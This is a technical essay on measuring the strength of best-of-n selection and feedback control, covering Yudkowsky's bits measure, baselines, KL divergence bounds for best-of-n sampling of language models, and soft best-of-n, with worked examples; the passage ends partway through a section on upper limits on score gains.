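# Measuring the strength of best-of-n selection and of feedback control

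## What selection and control are, and what measuring them requires

Selection and feedback control are two ways to get a better outcome than chance or neglect would produce. Selection generates several candidates, scores them and outputs one. Its simplest form, best-of-n, draws n independent samples from a fixed source and keeps the highest-scoring one. A photographer does this by taking sixteen shots of a scene and printing the sharpest. A feedback controller senses a system and acts on it while it runs, instead of choosing among candidates. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off.

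Selection and control can each be weak or strong. Picking the best of sixteen photographs is stronger selection than picking the best of two, and a good thermostat holds a room closer to its setting than a bad one. Statisticians and control engineers measure these strengths in different ways and in different units. A common scale would be useful mainly because selection and control share a risk. The score or sensor reading is often only a proxy for what people care about (sharpness for a good photograph, the temperature in the hall for the comfort of someone in the bedroom), and optimizing hard for a proxy can do damage. Measuring the strength of either process first requires deciding what quantity to measure, which is awkward for controllers.

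### Two clusters of cases

The distinction between selection and control comes from Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019). Demski, who works on the theory of agents, thought that people were using "optimizer" for two clusters of things and making mistakes as a result. He had no formal definition, so he worked from examples.

Demski's main case of selection is simulated annealing, a search algorithm that makes random changes to a candidate, keeps the improvements, and accepts some changes for the worse early on so that it doesn't get stuck. The algorithm can directly build any candidate in the space, such as one setting of all the weights in a neural network, and evaluate it. It does this many times before outputting a single choice. Earlier attempts don't affect how good a later candidate is, and it doesn't matter how bad the rejected candidates were. The most basic case is a filter,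 which accepts some items and rejects the rest in a single pass. Demski thinks that making only one pass limits how much a filter can achieve, and that natural selection is much more powerful because it repeats the filtering. Best-of-n is close to a filter, since it makes one pass and doesn't use the rejected candidates to produce better ones.

Demski's main example of control is a heat-seeking missile. It has sensors and actuators, and it must use its sensor readings to steer before the result of the flight is known. It flies only one path, and each turn changes both where it is and which turns remain open to it. A thermostat likewise has a sensor, an actuator, and a rule for correcting whatever the sensor shows to be off. In some devices of this kind, the rule is so spread out that no single part holds the target, and Demski treats plants as very complicated thermostats of that sort. A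 bottle cap holds water in well but has no sensor or actuator, and he wished for a measure of "control power" that would rate it very low.

Selection and control can both be used to find the same target. *Control vs Selection* (2024), a later essay, replaces the missile with a device that can teleport its user to any point in space and back. Whereas the missile finds the target by control, the user finds it by selection, teleporting to a point, looking around, returning, and trying another until the target turns up.

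The difference matters when measuring how strong the process is. All sixteen photographs exist, so anyone can compare the selector's winner with one picked at random. The alternatives to a missile's flight never took place, so to claim that it hit a small target, an observer has to compare the hit with where the missile would have gone with no steering, random steering, or the steering of a worse missile. Demski calls the selector's situation fairly objective and the controller's very subjective. He adds that a controller need not contain an explicit score, and without one the observer has to infer or supply it.

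Measuring a selector's strength in random tries requires fixing the source of those tries. A strong result is often described as one that would take a million random tries to match, and Stuart Armstrong (2012) asked in *How to measure optimisation power* what that means. A random try at writing a play could be a string of random letters or of random English words, and the number of tries needed to match a given play would be very different in each case. Best-of-n avoids this ambiguity only because its source is already fixed, so one random try means one draw from that source.

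### Cases on the border

Some systems have features of both selection and control. In the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem, a gambler must decide which of several slot machines with unknown payouts to play. Demski counts this as control because the gambler collects the winnings or losses from every pull, including those made only to learn about a machine. The problem still resembles a search for the best machine, since pulling one lever does not change what the others pay and every machine stays available.

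A chess program is a controller because it has to play each game well and cannot take a move back. But it chooses its moves by selection, comparing many possible continuations. This design is common, and putting a search inside a controller is the best known way to make a powerful one. Such a system's strength has two separate measures. Its strength as a selector is how good its chosen options are according to its own model of the world, while its strength as a controller is how good the actual results are. A robot with a thorough search and a bad map would do well on the first measure but poorly on the second, because it would choose routes that look clear on the map and collide with walls.

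The nesting also runs the other way. Engineers often find a controller by search, for instance by training a neural network in a physics simulation, and evolution produced controllers by testing them in the real world. A clever search algorithm is also somewhat like a controller, because it must choose which candidate to evaluate next, and each evaluation uses computing time that it cannot recover.

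Demski tried several ways of turning his clusters into a definition. One was that selectors get perfect feedback about each option and controllers do not. This fits the extremes (if evaluating an option takes infinite resources, all one can do is output one and try to make it good), but many search algorithms work with noisy evaluations, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Another was that in control, earlier choices change later ones, but the bandit is a counterexample. He got furthest by distinguishing offline processes, where only the end result matters, from online ones, where every step does. Evolution does not fit this distinction either, since he regards it as obviously selection although it looks more like an online process.

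He closes by tentatively suggesting that selection and control may be kinds of analysis rather than kinds of object, though he says he is still somewhat confused. We treat a system as a selector when we look inside it for options and an evaluation, and as a controller when we look from outside at how its one actual output fares. Most things suit one kind of analysis better than the other, but a game-playing program is worth analyzing both ways. If he is right, it is legitimate to ask for a selection-style number for a thermostat, though the number may be hard to produce.

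### Four things to fix before measuring

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) sets out most of what a measure of selection or control strength requires: a set of possible outcomes, a preference among them, and a default distribution over them. The measure also requires a time span.

It is not always obvious what to count as the outcome. For a thermostat, it could be the temperature in the hall at seven in the morning, the average temperature over a winter, or the temperature together with the fuel bill. A thermostat that does well on one of these may do badly on another.

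The measurement also needs a preference, given as either an ordering or a score. An ordering only ranks outcomes, while a score also gives the distances between them. Coming second out of three is much more impressive if second place is nearly as good as first and far above third than if it is barely better than third, but the ordering is the same in both cases. Armstrong had a similar complaint about measures that count only how hard a result is to find, because a machine's solution might be vastly harder to find than the human one but only slightly better.

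The baseline distribution gives the probabilities of the outcomes if the optimizer were absent or did nothing. (These can differ. An unsteered missile still lands somewhere.)

The time span matters because many processes improve with time. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that exhaustive search, which tries every possibility in turn, scores differently after ten minutes than after ten years. The reply was that the score should describe a particular system, including its hardware and power supply, rather than an algorithm in the abstract. That is sensible, but whoever measures the system still has to specify how long it runs.

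Of these choices the baseline causes most of the trouble. The discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* contains a good household example, a robot that tidies a room. Its owner is nearly certain that without the robot the room would have stayed a mess, and puts the chance of finding it tidy at 1 in 2,048. The robot goes in and the room ends up tidy. Each halving of a probability counts as one bit, and it takes eleven halvings to get from certainty to 1 in 2,048, so the robot scores 11 bits. (This is Eliezer Yudkowsky's measure, which uses the baseline probability of doing at least as well.)

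The robot can do the same work and leave the same tidy room but score differently if the baseline changes. If a flatmate would have tidied up on half of all days anyway, a tidy room has a chance of 1 in 2 and the robot scores 1 bit. If the baseline scatters twenty objects independently, each with an even chance of landing where it belongs, a tidy room has a chance of about one in a million and the robot scores 20 bits. (The last two figures are the author's calculation.)

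Counting the possible outcomes and treating them as equally likely isn't neutral, because the result depends on how the outcomes are listed. Another participant in that discussion proposed an absurd list in which one entry is that the laws of physics hold, and each of a huge number of other entries is a different way they break. On that list, anything that prefers unbroken physics counts as an extremely strong optimizer.

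### Whose baseline?

People disagree about whether a baseline is a fact about the world or about the observer. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, leans toward the observer. He treats an optimizer's strength as the surprise a person would feel at the result if they assumed no optimizer was present. Yudkowsky notes that a solution humans find obvious will therefore not impress a human, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would have great trouble finding it, because the human's own competence is already part of the baseline. *Optimization* (2026), a reference entry Yudkowsky last edited in May, goes further and calls optimization "a viewpoint we take on a process". The viewpoint helps with the chess program Stockfish, whose victory is easier to predict than its next move, but not with a ball on a complicated mountainside, where following the slope step by step gives better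 predictions.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about agency, defined as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. It argues that any measurement of agency needs a reference frame that specifies where the system's boundary lies, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. Even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees can be described as having 20 degrees as its goal. The argument is philosophical, without a formal proof, and concerns whether something is an agent more than how strong a controller is. But measuring a controller's strength raises the same boundary problem, because getting a baseline for a thermostat requires removing it and deciding whether to remove the boiler too.

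Several critics in the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that if strength is surprise, a person who knew everything would never see an optimizer. One of them compared getting a taco in Berkeley with getting one in a desert. The second is harder because of what deserts contain, regardless of what anyone believes. A baseline that makes tacos rare in deserts would capture this difference, but the critic thought that working out the right baseline was the entire problem.

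One reply is that the objection confuses knowledge of what actually happens with knowledge of what would have happened without the robot. The measure compares the actual world with a fixed alternative, so learning more about the actual world need not shrink the number. An owner who grows more certain that the room would have stayed untidy without the robot credits it with more bits. Anyone who objects to imagined alternatives can run an experiment instead, setting up the same messy room twice and recording what happens with the robot and without it.

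In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) drops improbability as the test and instead looks for systems that move toward a small set of target states from a wide range of starting states, even when disturbed along the way. A ball in a valley qualifies weakly. A system that also includes a robot to lift the ball over obstacles qualifies more strongly, because it can withstand more kinds of disturbance. This test doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. But someone who wants a single figure for robustness must still decide which disturbances to count and how heavily to weight them. For example, the ball still reaches the bottom after a push, but not after being reshaped into a cube. Choosing those weights serves much the same purpose as choosing a baseline.

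When people can reset a device and run it again, a controlled experiment settles most of the argument about the baseline. Once somebody has specified the comparison condition, the distribution of outcomes under it is as factual as any other measurement. But no experiment can determine which condition to use. The experimenter would get different numbers with the robot out of the room, switched off in the room, or moving about at random, and all of them would be correct. A figure for a controller's strength therefore means little unless the comparison condition is reported with it. One-off events are harder to measure because nobody can rerun them, so the baseline has to come from a model.

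### Bits, nats and the averages built from them

An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information. A fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit, and three heads in a row carry 3. The natural logarithm gives the same quantity in nats, which make many formulas shorter. One nat is 1.44 bits, so a fair coin landing heads carries 0.69 nats. A six on a fair die carries 2.58 bits, or 1.79 nats.

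Entropy is the average of this quantity over everything that might happen, each outcome weighted by its probability:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

Entropy measures uncertainty before the event. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die 2.58 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, since most tosses turn out as expected.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares two distributions. Take P as the distribution of outcomes with the optimizer at work and Q as the baseline. Then

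D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

which is the average log-ratio of the optimized to the baseline probability, averaged over optimized outcomes. Suppose the baseline is a fair coin and some trick makes it land heads three times in four. The divergence is 0.75 × log₂(1.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.5), or 0.19 bits. A trick that always produced heads would score a full bit. Swapping P and Q in the first case gives 0.21 bits, so the order matters. If the optimizer sometimes produces an outcome to which the baseline gives no probability at all, the divergence is infinite. It is also blind to preference: a trick that favours tails three times in four scores the same 0.19 bits, even for someone who wanted heads. KL divergence measures how far the distribution moved, and somebody has to check separately whether it moved the right way.

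Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the entropy of another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X|Y) is the average entropy left in X once Y is known. Roll a die behind a screen and announce only whether the result is odd or even. Six possibilities shrink to three, the entropy falls from 2.58 bits to 1.58, and the announcement was worth 1 bit. An unreliable announcement is worth less. If a friend reports a fair coin toss and gets it right nine times in ten, the report is worth 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Sensors are unreliable friends of this kind, which is why the quantity matters for control.

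For continuous quantities such as temperature, integrals replace sums, and entropy depends on the units. Recording a temperature in tenths of a degree instead of degrees adds log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, to its entropy. KL divergence and mutual information do not depend on the units.

### Two running examples

We use two examples throughout, a selector and a controller, both simple enough to calculate by hand. The selector, best-of-16, draws sixteen independent scores from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1) and keeps the highest. A single draw exceeds 2 about 2.3% of the time, and the best of sixteen does so about 31% of the time (author's calculation).

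The controller acts on an error, the gap between the temperature of something like a room and its target. At each time step the error changes by the rule

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

Here x(t) is the error at step t, u(t) is the control action, and w(t) is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 1, independent from step to step. The noise represents the weather, open doors and everything else that disturbs the room. Without control, the room keeps nine tenths of its error from one step to the next, so disturbances fade slowly and new ones add to what remains.

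| | Best-of-16 | Temperature-like error |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | score of the candidate kept | error x at a single time step |
| Ordering | higher is better | closer to zero is better |
| Baseline distribution | one draw: normal, mean 0, variance 1 | no action, u = 0 at every step: normal, mean 0, variance 5.26 |
| Time span | one round of sixteen draws | long enough for the baseline variance to settle |

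The figure of 5.26 is the author's calculation. With no control action, each step multiplies the variance V by 0.9² = 0.81 and adds 1 for the noise. The variance settles where V = 0.81V + 1, which gives V = 1/0.19 ≈ 5.26, or a typical error of about 2.3 units.

This baseline depends on the time span. If the room starts exactly on target, the uncontrolled variance is 1 after one step, 1.81 after two and 4.62 after ten. Even a perfect controller would show no advantage after the first step, because it has had no error to correct. The baseline also depends on what "no controller" means. If it means a faulty heater that adds its own independent random action of variance 1 at every step, the baseline variance settles at 10.5 instead of 5.26, and any controller will look stronger by comparison.

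## Counting the bits of a best-of-n selection

The tidying robot's 11 bits were a score on Yudkowsky's measure from *Measuring Optimization Power*, which as a formula is:

score in bits = −log₂ P(a baseline outcome is at least as good)

In the running example, a winner with a score of exactly 2 earns 5.46 bits, since a single draw from the bell curve reaches 2 only 2.3% of the time. (The worked figures from here on are the author's calculations unless the sentence credits a source.)

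Yudkowsky takes the logarithm because the raw odds quickly become unmanageable. Matching a Shakespeare play by shuffling the letters of a book would take far more than a trillion tries. He doesn't expect anyone to calculate the exact number for most real problems, but offers it as a standard for rougher methods to approximate. Best-of-n is an exception because its source is fixed and its rule is simple, so a few lines of algebra give exact answers.

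### Rare results and good results

Armstrong objected in *How to measure optimisation power* that the bits reflect how hard a result is to find, not how good it is. Commenters defended the measure. One imagined a problem whose solutions have values between 0 and 1, with half of them worth at least 0.99. One bit of optimization is then enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. The commenter attributed this to how common good solutions are in that problem, not to a flaw in the optimizer or the measure. Another commenter noted that someone maximizing money and someone maximizing the logarithm of money rank all outcomes identically. They would assign the same investment the same number of bits but disagree about how much better it was than the next one.

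A separate complaint in that discussion was that the bits don't reflect how much reasoning a problem takes. Finding the number to add to 3 to get 10 takes one subtraction, while nobody knows a fast general method for finding the truth values that satisfy a long logical formula. If a random guess had the same chance of solving either problem, a pocket calculator would score as many bits on the first as a machine that could solve any such formula would score on the second.

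Armstrong is right about what the measure leaves out, and all the counts below leave it out too, because they depend only on how the candidates rank. The advantage is that stretching or squeezing the scores doesn't change the counts, so the same numbers apply to the sharpness of photographs and to draws from a bell curve. Calculating how far the score itself rises also requires the shape of its distribution.

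### From percentiles to bits

Let u be the winner's percentile, meaning the share of baseline draws that score below it. A photograph with u = 0.9 is sharper than nine tenths of the shots the photographer might have taken. When scores are continuous, so that ties never happen, the percentile of a single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws lands below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. The slope of that curve gives the density of the winner's percentile:

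density of u = n·uⁿ⁻¹

The baseline density is 1 everywhere, so n·uⁿ⁻¹ is also the ratio of the optimized to the baseline probability. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives the same ratio for general outcome spaces. For best-of-16, the winner comes from the top tenth of the baseline 81% of the time and from the bottom half once in 65,536 rounds.

This density gives three different counts of bits. One is the largest log-ratio, which is log n because the ratio n·uⁿ⁻¹ is highest at u = 1, where it equals n. For n = 16 that is 4 bits.

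The KL divergence is the average of the log-ratio over winners, which is ln n + (n−1) times the average of ln u. With density n·uⁿ⁻¹, the average of ln u is −1/n, and so

KL divergence = ln n − (n−1)/n

in nats. For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits.

The remaining count is the average of Yudkowsky's score, −ln(1−u) in nats. For a single draw this quantity has the same distribution as the lifetime of a light bulb that lasts a year on average and doesn't age. The best of n draws corresponds to the last of n such bulbs to fail. With n bulbs burning, the first failure comes after 1/n of a year on average, the next after a further 1/(n−1), and the last bulb survives alone for one more year. The total is the harmonic number

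Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

The best of 16 draws scores an average of H₁₆ = 3.38 nats, or 4.88 bits. A single draw, with no selection, averages H₁ = 1 nat, or 1.44 bits. Selection accounts for the difference of 3.43 bits.

| n | Largest log-ratio (bits) | KL divergence (bits) | Average Yudkowsky score (bits) | Excess over one draw (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.28 | 2.16 | 0.72 |
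| 4 | 2 | 0.92 | 3.01 | 1.56 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.65 | 4.88 | 3.43 |
| 64 | 6 | 4.58 | 6.84 | 5.40 |
| 256 | 8 | 6.56 | 8.84 | 7.39 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 8.56 | 10.83 | 9.39 |

For large n, each doubling of n adds about one bit to every count. Going from 16 draws to 1,024 therefore takes 64 times the work but adds only about 6 bits.

### What each count is good for

The 4 bits limit how much best-of-16 can raise the probability of any output, which an average could not do. Best-of-16 can make an output at most sixteen times as likely as it is in a single draw, because an output can only win if at least one of the sixteen draws produces it. If a source makes a certain dangerous error with probability one in a million per draw, best-of-16 selects that error with probability at most sixteen in a million per round, whatever the scoring rule.

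The 2.65 bits measure how far the whole distribution of outputs has moved. A comment under *Measuring Optimization Power* helps explain how this differs from Yudkowsky's count. The commenter objected that his measure uses the probability of doing at least this well, as p-values do, when it should compare the probability of the exact result with an optimizer and without one. For example, if any optimizer present would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that there was none, even though luck alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

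In best-of-16, a winner at the 80th percentile counts as 2.32 bits by Yudkowsky's measure. Yet best-of-16 produces winners at that percentile only 0.56 times as often as a single draw, so seeing one is mild evidence against selection. The ratio does not pass 1 until about the 83rd percentile. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, so one best-of-16 output gives an average of 2.65 bits of evidence for best-of-16 over a single draw. Evidence from independent rounds adds up, so ten outputs give 26.5 bits on average.

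The 4.88 bits describe how lucky a single draw would have to be, on average, to match the winner. This is the figure to compare with the robot's 11 bits or any other score on Yudkowsky's measure, while the excess of 3.43 bits better measures what selection contributes. Either figure should be estimated from many rounds, because the score varies between rounds of best-of-16 with a standard deviation of 1.8 bits, which makes a single winner's score weak evidence of the selector's strength.

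A different selection rule shows why the largest log-ratio and the KL divergence can differ. Suppose the photographer keeps shooting until a picture clears a fixed bar that only the top sixteenth of shots clear. This also takes sixteen shots on average. Every picture above the bar becomes sixteen times as likely as before, and no other picture is ever selected, so the largest log-ratio and the KL divergence are both 4 bits. Best-of-16 has the same largest log-ratio but a lower KL divergence, because the best of sixteen shots is sometimes mediocre.

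Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, compared the two rules by win rate, the chance that the output beats a fresh single draw. For best-of-n with continuous scores, the win rate is n/(n+1), because each of the n+1 draws is equally likely to be the best and the selector chooses from n of them. Best-of-16 therefore has a win rate of 94.1%, compared with 96.9% for the bar that admits one shot in sixteen. If the photographer lowers the bar until its KL divergence is also 2.65 bits, its win rate falls to 92.0%. The bar thus has the higher win rate when both rules use the same average number of draws, but best-of-n has the higher win rate at the same KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues reached the same conclusion in general terms.

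### Why the KL formula is only an upper bound

Best-of-n is a popular method for language models. The model writes n responses to a prompt, and a separate scoring program picks one. Papers on the method commonly gave ln n − (n−1)/n as its exact KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound when the number of possible outputs is finite, as it is for text of limited length.

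To see why, lay the possible outputs along a line from 0 to 1, worst to best, and give each one a block as long as its baseline probability. A single draw drops a point on the line at random and outputs whichever block it hits. Best-of-n drops n points and outputs the block under the rightmost one. If an output's block runs from F⁻ to F, best-of-n therefore produces it with probability

Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ

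The position of the rightmost point has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the KL divergence of that position is exactly ln n − (n−1)/n. But the output identifies only the block containing that point. Merging positions into blocks averages out the differences within each block, which can only lower the KL divergence. The reduction is almost zero for very short blocks but can be large for long ones.

In Beirami and colleagues' smallest example there are just two outputs, a good one and a bad one, each with probability 1/2. Best-of-n outputs the bad one only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The true KL divergence is

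ln 2 − h(1/2ⁿ)

where h is the entropy, in nats, of a coin with that probability of heads. At n = 2 the good output comes up three times in four, exactly like the trick coin that scored 0.19 bits earlier, while the formula gives 0.28. At n = 16 the true value is 1.00 bits and the formula gives 2.65. At n = 1,024 the true value is still 1.00 bits, because the good output was already almost certain, and the formula has reached 8.56. The true figure can never exceed ln 2 nats, which is 1 bit, but the formula grows without limit.

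The formula is accurate when the n draws are very unlikely to include the same output twice. Beirami and colleagues showed that it overstates the KL divergence, in nats, by at most 2n(n−1) times the probability that two baseline draws are identical. If that probability is 1 in 100,000, the error for best-of-16 is at most 0.007 bits. When no single output has probability above δ, the formula is accurate if n²δ is much smaller than 1.

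The formula fails when n is large enough for the best output to turn up repeatedly. If the source gives the best possible output probability ε, the KL divergence cannot rise above ln(1/ε), because selection can do no more than produce that output every time. In one of Beirami and colleagues' examples, the best of five outputs has probability 1 in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. As n grows, the KL divergence first levels off near 2 bits, because selection soon produces the second-best output almost every time. It starts climbing again only when n is around 10,000 and the best output begins to appear, and it ends at 13.3 bits. The formula doesn't show this plateau because it rises smoothly throughout.

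Short factual questions produce the same problem in practice. Beirami and colleagues tested prompts from a public collection on Gemma, a language model from Google. For a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", where a few responses have most of the probability, the formula was already loose at n of about 20. Plots of improvement against KL divergence that use the formula therefore overstate how far best-of-n moved the model, and the true trade-off is at least as good as the published one.

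### An estimate from the winner's probability

Calculating the exact KL divergence requires the baseline probability and the rank of every possible output, which nobody has for a language model. Beirami and colleagues proposed an estimate that needs only the baseline probability ε of the output that won:

dₙ(ε) = (1−ε)ⁿ · [ln n + (n−1)·ln(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + [1−(1−ε)ⁿ] · ln([1−(1−ε)ⁿ]/ε)

The expression treats the winner as the best possible output, occupying a block of length ε at the top of the line, and treats everything below it as continuous. The result is almost the same as the old formula when ε is tiny, and close to the ceiling, ln(1/ε), when nε is large. For n = 16, the estimate is 2.65 bits for a winner with a baseline probability of 1%, 2.16 bits for one with 20%, and 1.00 bits for one with 50%. The last value agrees with the two-outcome example.

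Beirami and colleagues proved that dₙ(ε) is an upper bound when ε is the probability of the best possible output. In practice, the user sees only the winner, which may not be the best possible output. The researchers conjecture that the average estimate is still an upper bound in that case, and no exception appeared in tens of thousands of randomly generated test cases. They also proved that the estimate is never negative and never larger than the old formula, so using it instead cannot make the overstatement worse. The estimate can be noisy when a rare, excellent output appears in some rounds and not in others.

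### Measuring a real sampler

Two draws can tie in two ways. They may be the same output, which the block argument already allows for, or different outputs with the same score, which the results above exclude by assumption. The second kind of tie is common when scores have few levels. Suppose a programmer has a model write sixteen programs and keeps one that passes a test, when 30% of the model's programs pass. Even if all sixteen programs are different, the selection depends only on whether each one passes, so the true KL divergence is 1.70 bits, while the old formula gives 2.65.

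The remedy is to give each score level one block, with F⁻ as the probability of scoring lower and F as the probability of scoring lower or the same. If the selector breaks ties at random, or by keeping whichever candidate came first, every output on a level gains by the same factor:

ratio = (Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ) / (F − F⁻)

A selector that breaks ties by another property, such as choosing the shortest response, is also selecting for that property, so its score should include length in that case. Ties also change Yudkowsky's count, because it includes equally good outcomes. In the programming example, a pass counts as 1.74 bits and a failure as 0, so a single unselected draw averages 0.52 bits, and this is the average to subtract instead of 1.44.

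Many commercial models return text without its probability, which rules out the estimate dₙ(ε). In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a method that doesn't need this probability while studying how to predict from past records whether best-of-n will improve real results. Because the ratio above depends only on rank, they estimate it for a given response by drawing a pool of extra responses to the same prompt and counting how many score lower and how many tie. Their estimator averages over every possible group of n−1 rivals from the pool, giving the response a share of 1/(t+1) when t rivals are copies of it. One pool of M responses works for every n up to M+1.

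The average logarithm of these ratios over a series of winners estimates the KL divergence. This last step is the author's adaptation. Noise in the ratios pulls the average logarithm down, so the pool should be much larger than n. Schweisthal and colleagues had 512 stored responses per prompt in their experiments on school mathematics problems.

Either method must be applied to one prompt at a time, because each prompt has its own baseline distribution. A percentile among responses to all prompts would mix the quality of a response with the difficulty of its prompt. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to one question and never repeats itself on another. Best-of-16 then has a KL divergence of 0 bits for the first question and 2.65 bits for the second. The average, 1.32 bits, is a fair summary for an even mixture of such prompts but describes neither prompt, so the results should also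 include the spread across prompts. The number of rounds need not be large, because each estimate dₙ(ε) for best-of-16 lies between 0 and 2.65 bits, and the average of 100 independent rounds therefore has a standard error of at most 0.13 bits.

The final report should give both n and the estimated KL divergence. n determines how much sampling is required and guarantees that no output became more than n times as likely. The KL estimate shows how far selection actually shifted the distribution within that limit. If n is 1,000 and the KL divergence is 1 bit, the source has little variety or the score has few levels, and drawing another thousand candidates will hardly change the output.

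### Soft best-of-n

Best-of-n always takes the top candidate, so the only way to adjust its strength is to change n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced a version with a second control. It draws n candidates, then picks candidate i with probability proportional to exp(rᵢ/λ), where rᵢ is the candidate's score and λ is a positive temperature. When λ is close to 0, the method almost always picks the top candidate, as in ordinary best-of-n, but when λ is very large, all candidates have nearly equal chances and the output is effectively a baseline draw.

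If the temperature λ stays fixed while n grows, the output distribution approaches the tilted distribution, which is the baseline reweighted by exp(r/λ). The KL divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The tilted distribution has the highest average score of all distributions at the same KL divergence from the baseline. In one example with three possible outputs, ordinary best-of-n fell short of the best possible trade-off between score and KL divergence until n reached about 50, while the soft version came close to it at smaller n with a suitable temperature.

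Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) proved in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* that soft best-of-n never has a larger KL divergence from the baseline than the tilted distribution it approaches as n grows. For scores from a standard normal distribution and a temperature of λ = 1, tilting moves the bell curve up by 1 without changing its width, which gives a KL divergence of half a nat, or 0.72 bits. Soft best-of-n at that temperature therefore stays at or below 0.72 bits for every n, while ordinary best-of-n exceeds 0.72 bits at n = 4.

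An earlier bound requires only the range of the scores. For scores between 0 and 1, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, showed that

KL divergence ≤ ln( n / (1 + (n−1)·exp(−1/λ)) )

This bound is easy to calculate but can be very loose. At λ = 1 and n = 16 it gives 1.30 bits. If the baseline spreads scores evenly between 0 and 1, the tilted distribution's KL divergence, which the true value cannot exceed, is only 0.06 bits. As λ goes to 0, the bound becomes ln n nats, which is weaker than the bound of ln n − (n−1)/n nats for ordinary best-of-n.

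Phan and colleagues give a better upper bound on the KL divergence of soft best-of-n, using the selection probabilities themselves. The bound is log n minus the entropy of those probabilities, averaged over many sets of candidates. Four candidates with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 contribute 2 − 1.36 = 0.64 bits, whereas four with equal probabilities contribute nothing. The bound is never looser than the one from the range alone, and it exceeds the KL divergence of the tilted distribution by less than ln 2 nats. Their numerical search suggests that the largest excess is nearer 0.15 nats.

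They checked the bound on a source with eight possible outputs, where they could calculate the exact answer. They kept the source and the range of scores fixed and moved the high scores from common outputs to rare ones. The true KL divergence rose substantially and the entropy-based bound followed it closely, while the bound from the range did not change. In further tests, averaging over 16 sets of candidates was enough for a reliable upper bound, and 64 sets came very close to the exact average. The method is less useful at temperatures near 0, where one candidate has nearly all the probability and the bound approaches log n. At those temperatures, the estimate dₙ(ε) for ordinary best-of-n is better.

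## Estimating how much selection raises the score

For a given n, how much best-of-n selection raises the score depends on the spread of the baseline scores and the shape of their upper tail. Suppose a photographer takes sixteen shots and keeps the sharpest. This selection has a KL divergence of 2.65 bits whether the photographer works from a tripod or from a moving car. On the tripod, all sixteen shots are about equally sharp, so the best one is hardly better than the rest. In the car, most shots are blurred and a few are not, so picking the best makes a large difference.

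### From ranks to scores

Statisticians call the values of a sample, sorted from lowest to highest, its order statistics. The winner of best-of-n is the top one. Its percentile u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so if Q(u) is the score at percentile u, then

average winning score = ∫₀¹ Q(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

For sixteen standard normal scores, the integral is 1.77. Looking up the score at the winner's average percentile, 94.1%, underestimates this at 1.56. Normal scores spread out toward the top, so a winner some distance above that percentile raises the average score more than one equally far below reduces it.

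The light bulbs from the previous section help explain how the shape of the baseline score distribution affects the gain from selection. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses a result by the mathematician Alfréd Rényi to write the winner's score as a function of the lifetime of the last of n bulbs to burn out. The function depends only on the baseline scores. That lifetime is Yudkowsky's score in nats, so the function converts nats to score. If the baseline scores follow an exponential distribution, as the bulb lifetimes do, each extra nat raises the score by the same amount. With normal scores, each nat adds less than the one before, and with a power law, each adds more.

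The table gives the gain in standard deviations of the baseline score. The gain is the average winning score minus the average baseline score. In the power law used here, a draw exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x ≥ 1.

| Baseline scores | Gain from best-of-16 | Gain from best-of-1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between two limits | 1.53 | 1.73 |
| Normal | 1.77 | 3.25 |
| Exponential | 2.38 | 6.51 |
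| Power law | 2.24 | 14.03 |

Every row in a column has the same KL divergence. At n = 16, selection even raises the score less for the power law than for the exponential, because much of the power law's standard deviation comes from scores so rare that sixteen draws usually miss them. A trial with a small n is therefore little help in predicting how much a large n will raise the score.

### Upper limits on the gain

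Someone who knows only the standard deviation σ can still limit the gain. Subtracting the baseline average μ from the integral above gives

gain = ∫₀¹ (Q(u) − μ)·(n·uⁿ⁻¹ − 1) du

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average product of two quantities is at most the product of their root-mean-square sizes. The first factor has root-mean-square size σ. The mean square of the second is (n−1)²/(2n−1), which Mroueh lists as the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n, another measure of how far a distribution has moved. So

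gain ≤ σ·(n−1)/√(2n−1)

or 2.69σ for n = 16. This variance bound holds for every distribution with a finite variance. It is exact only when the score is proportional to the (n−1)th power of the percentile, apart from a constant. For n = 2 that means uniform scores. For n = 16 it means a strange score that is close to its minimum for most draws and shoots up among the top few.

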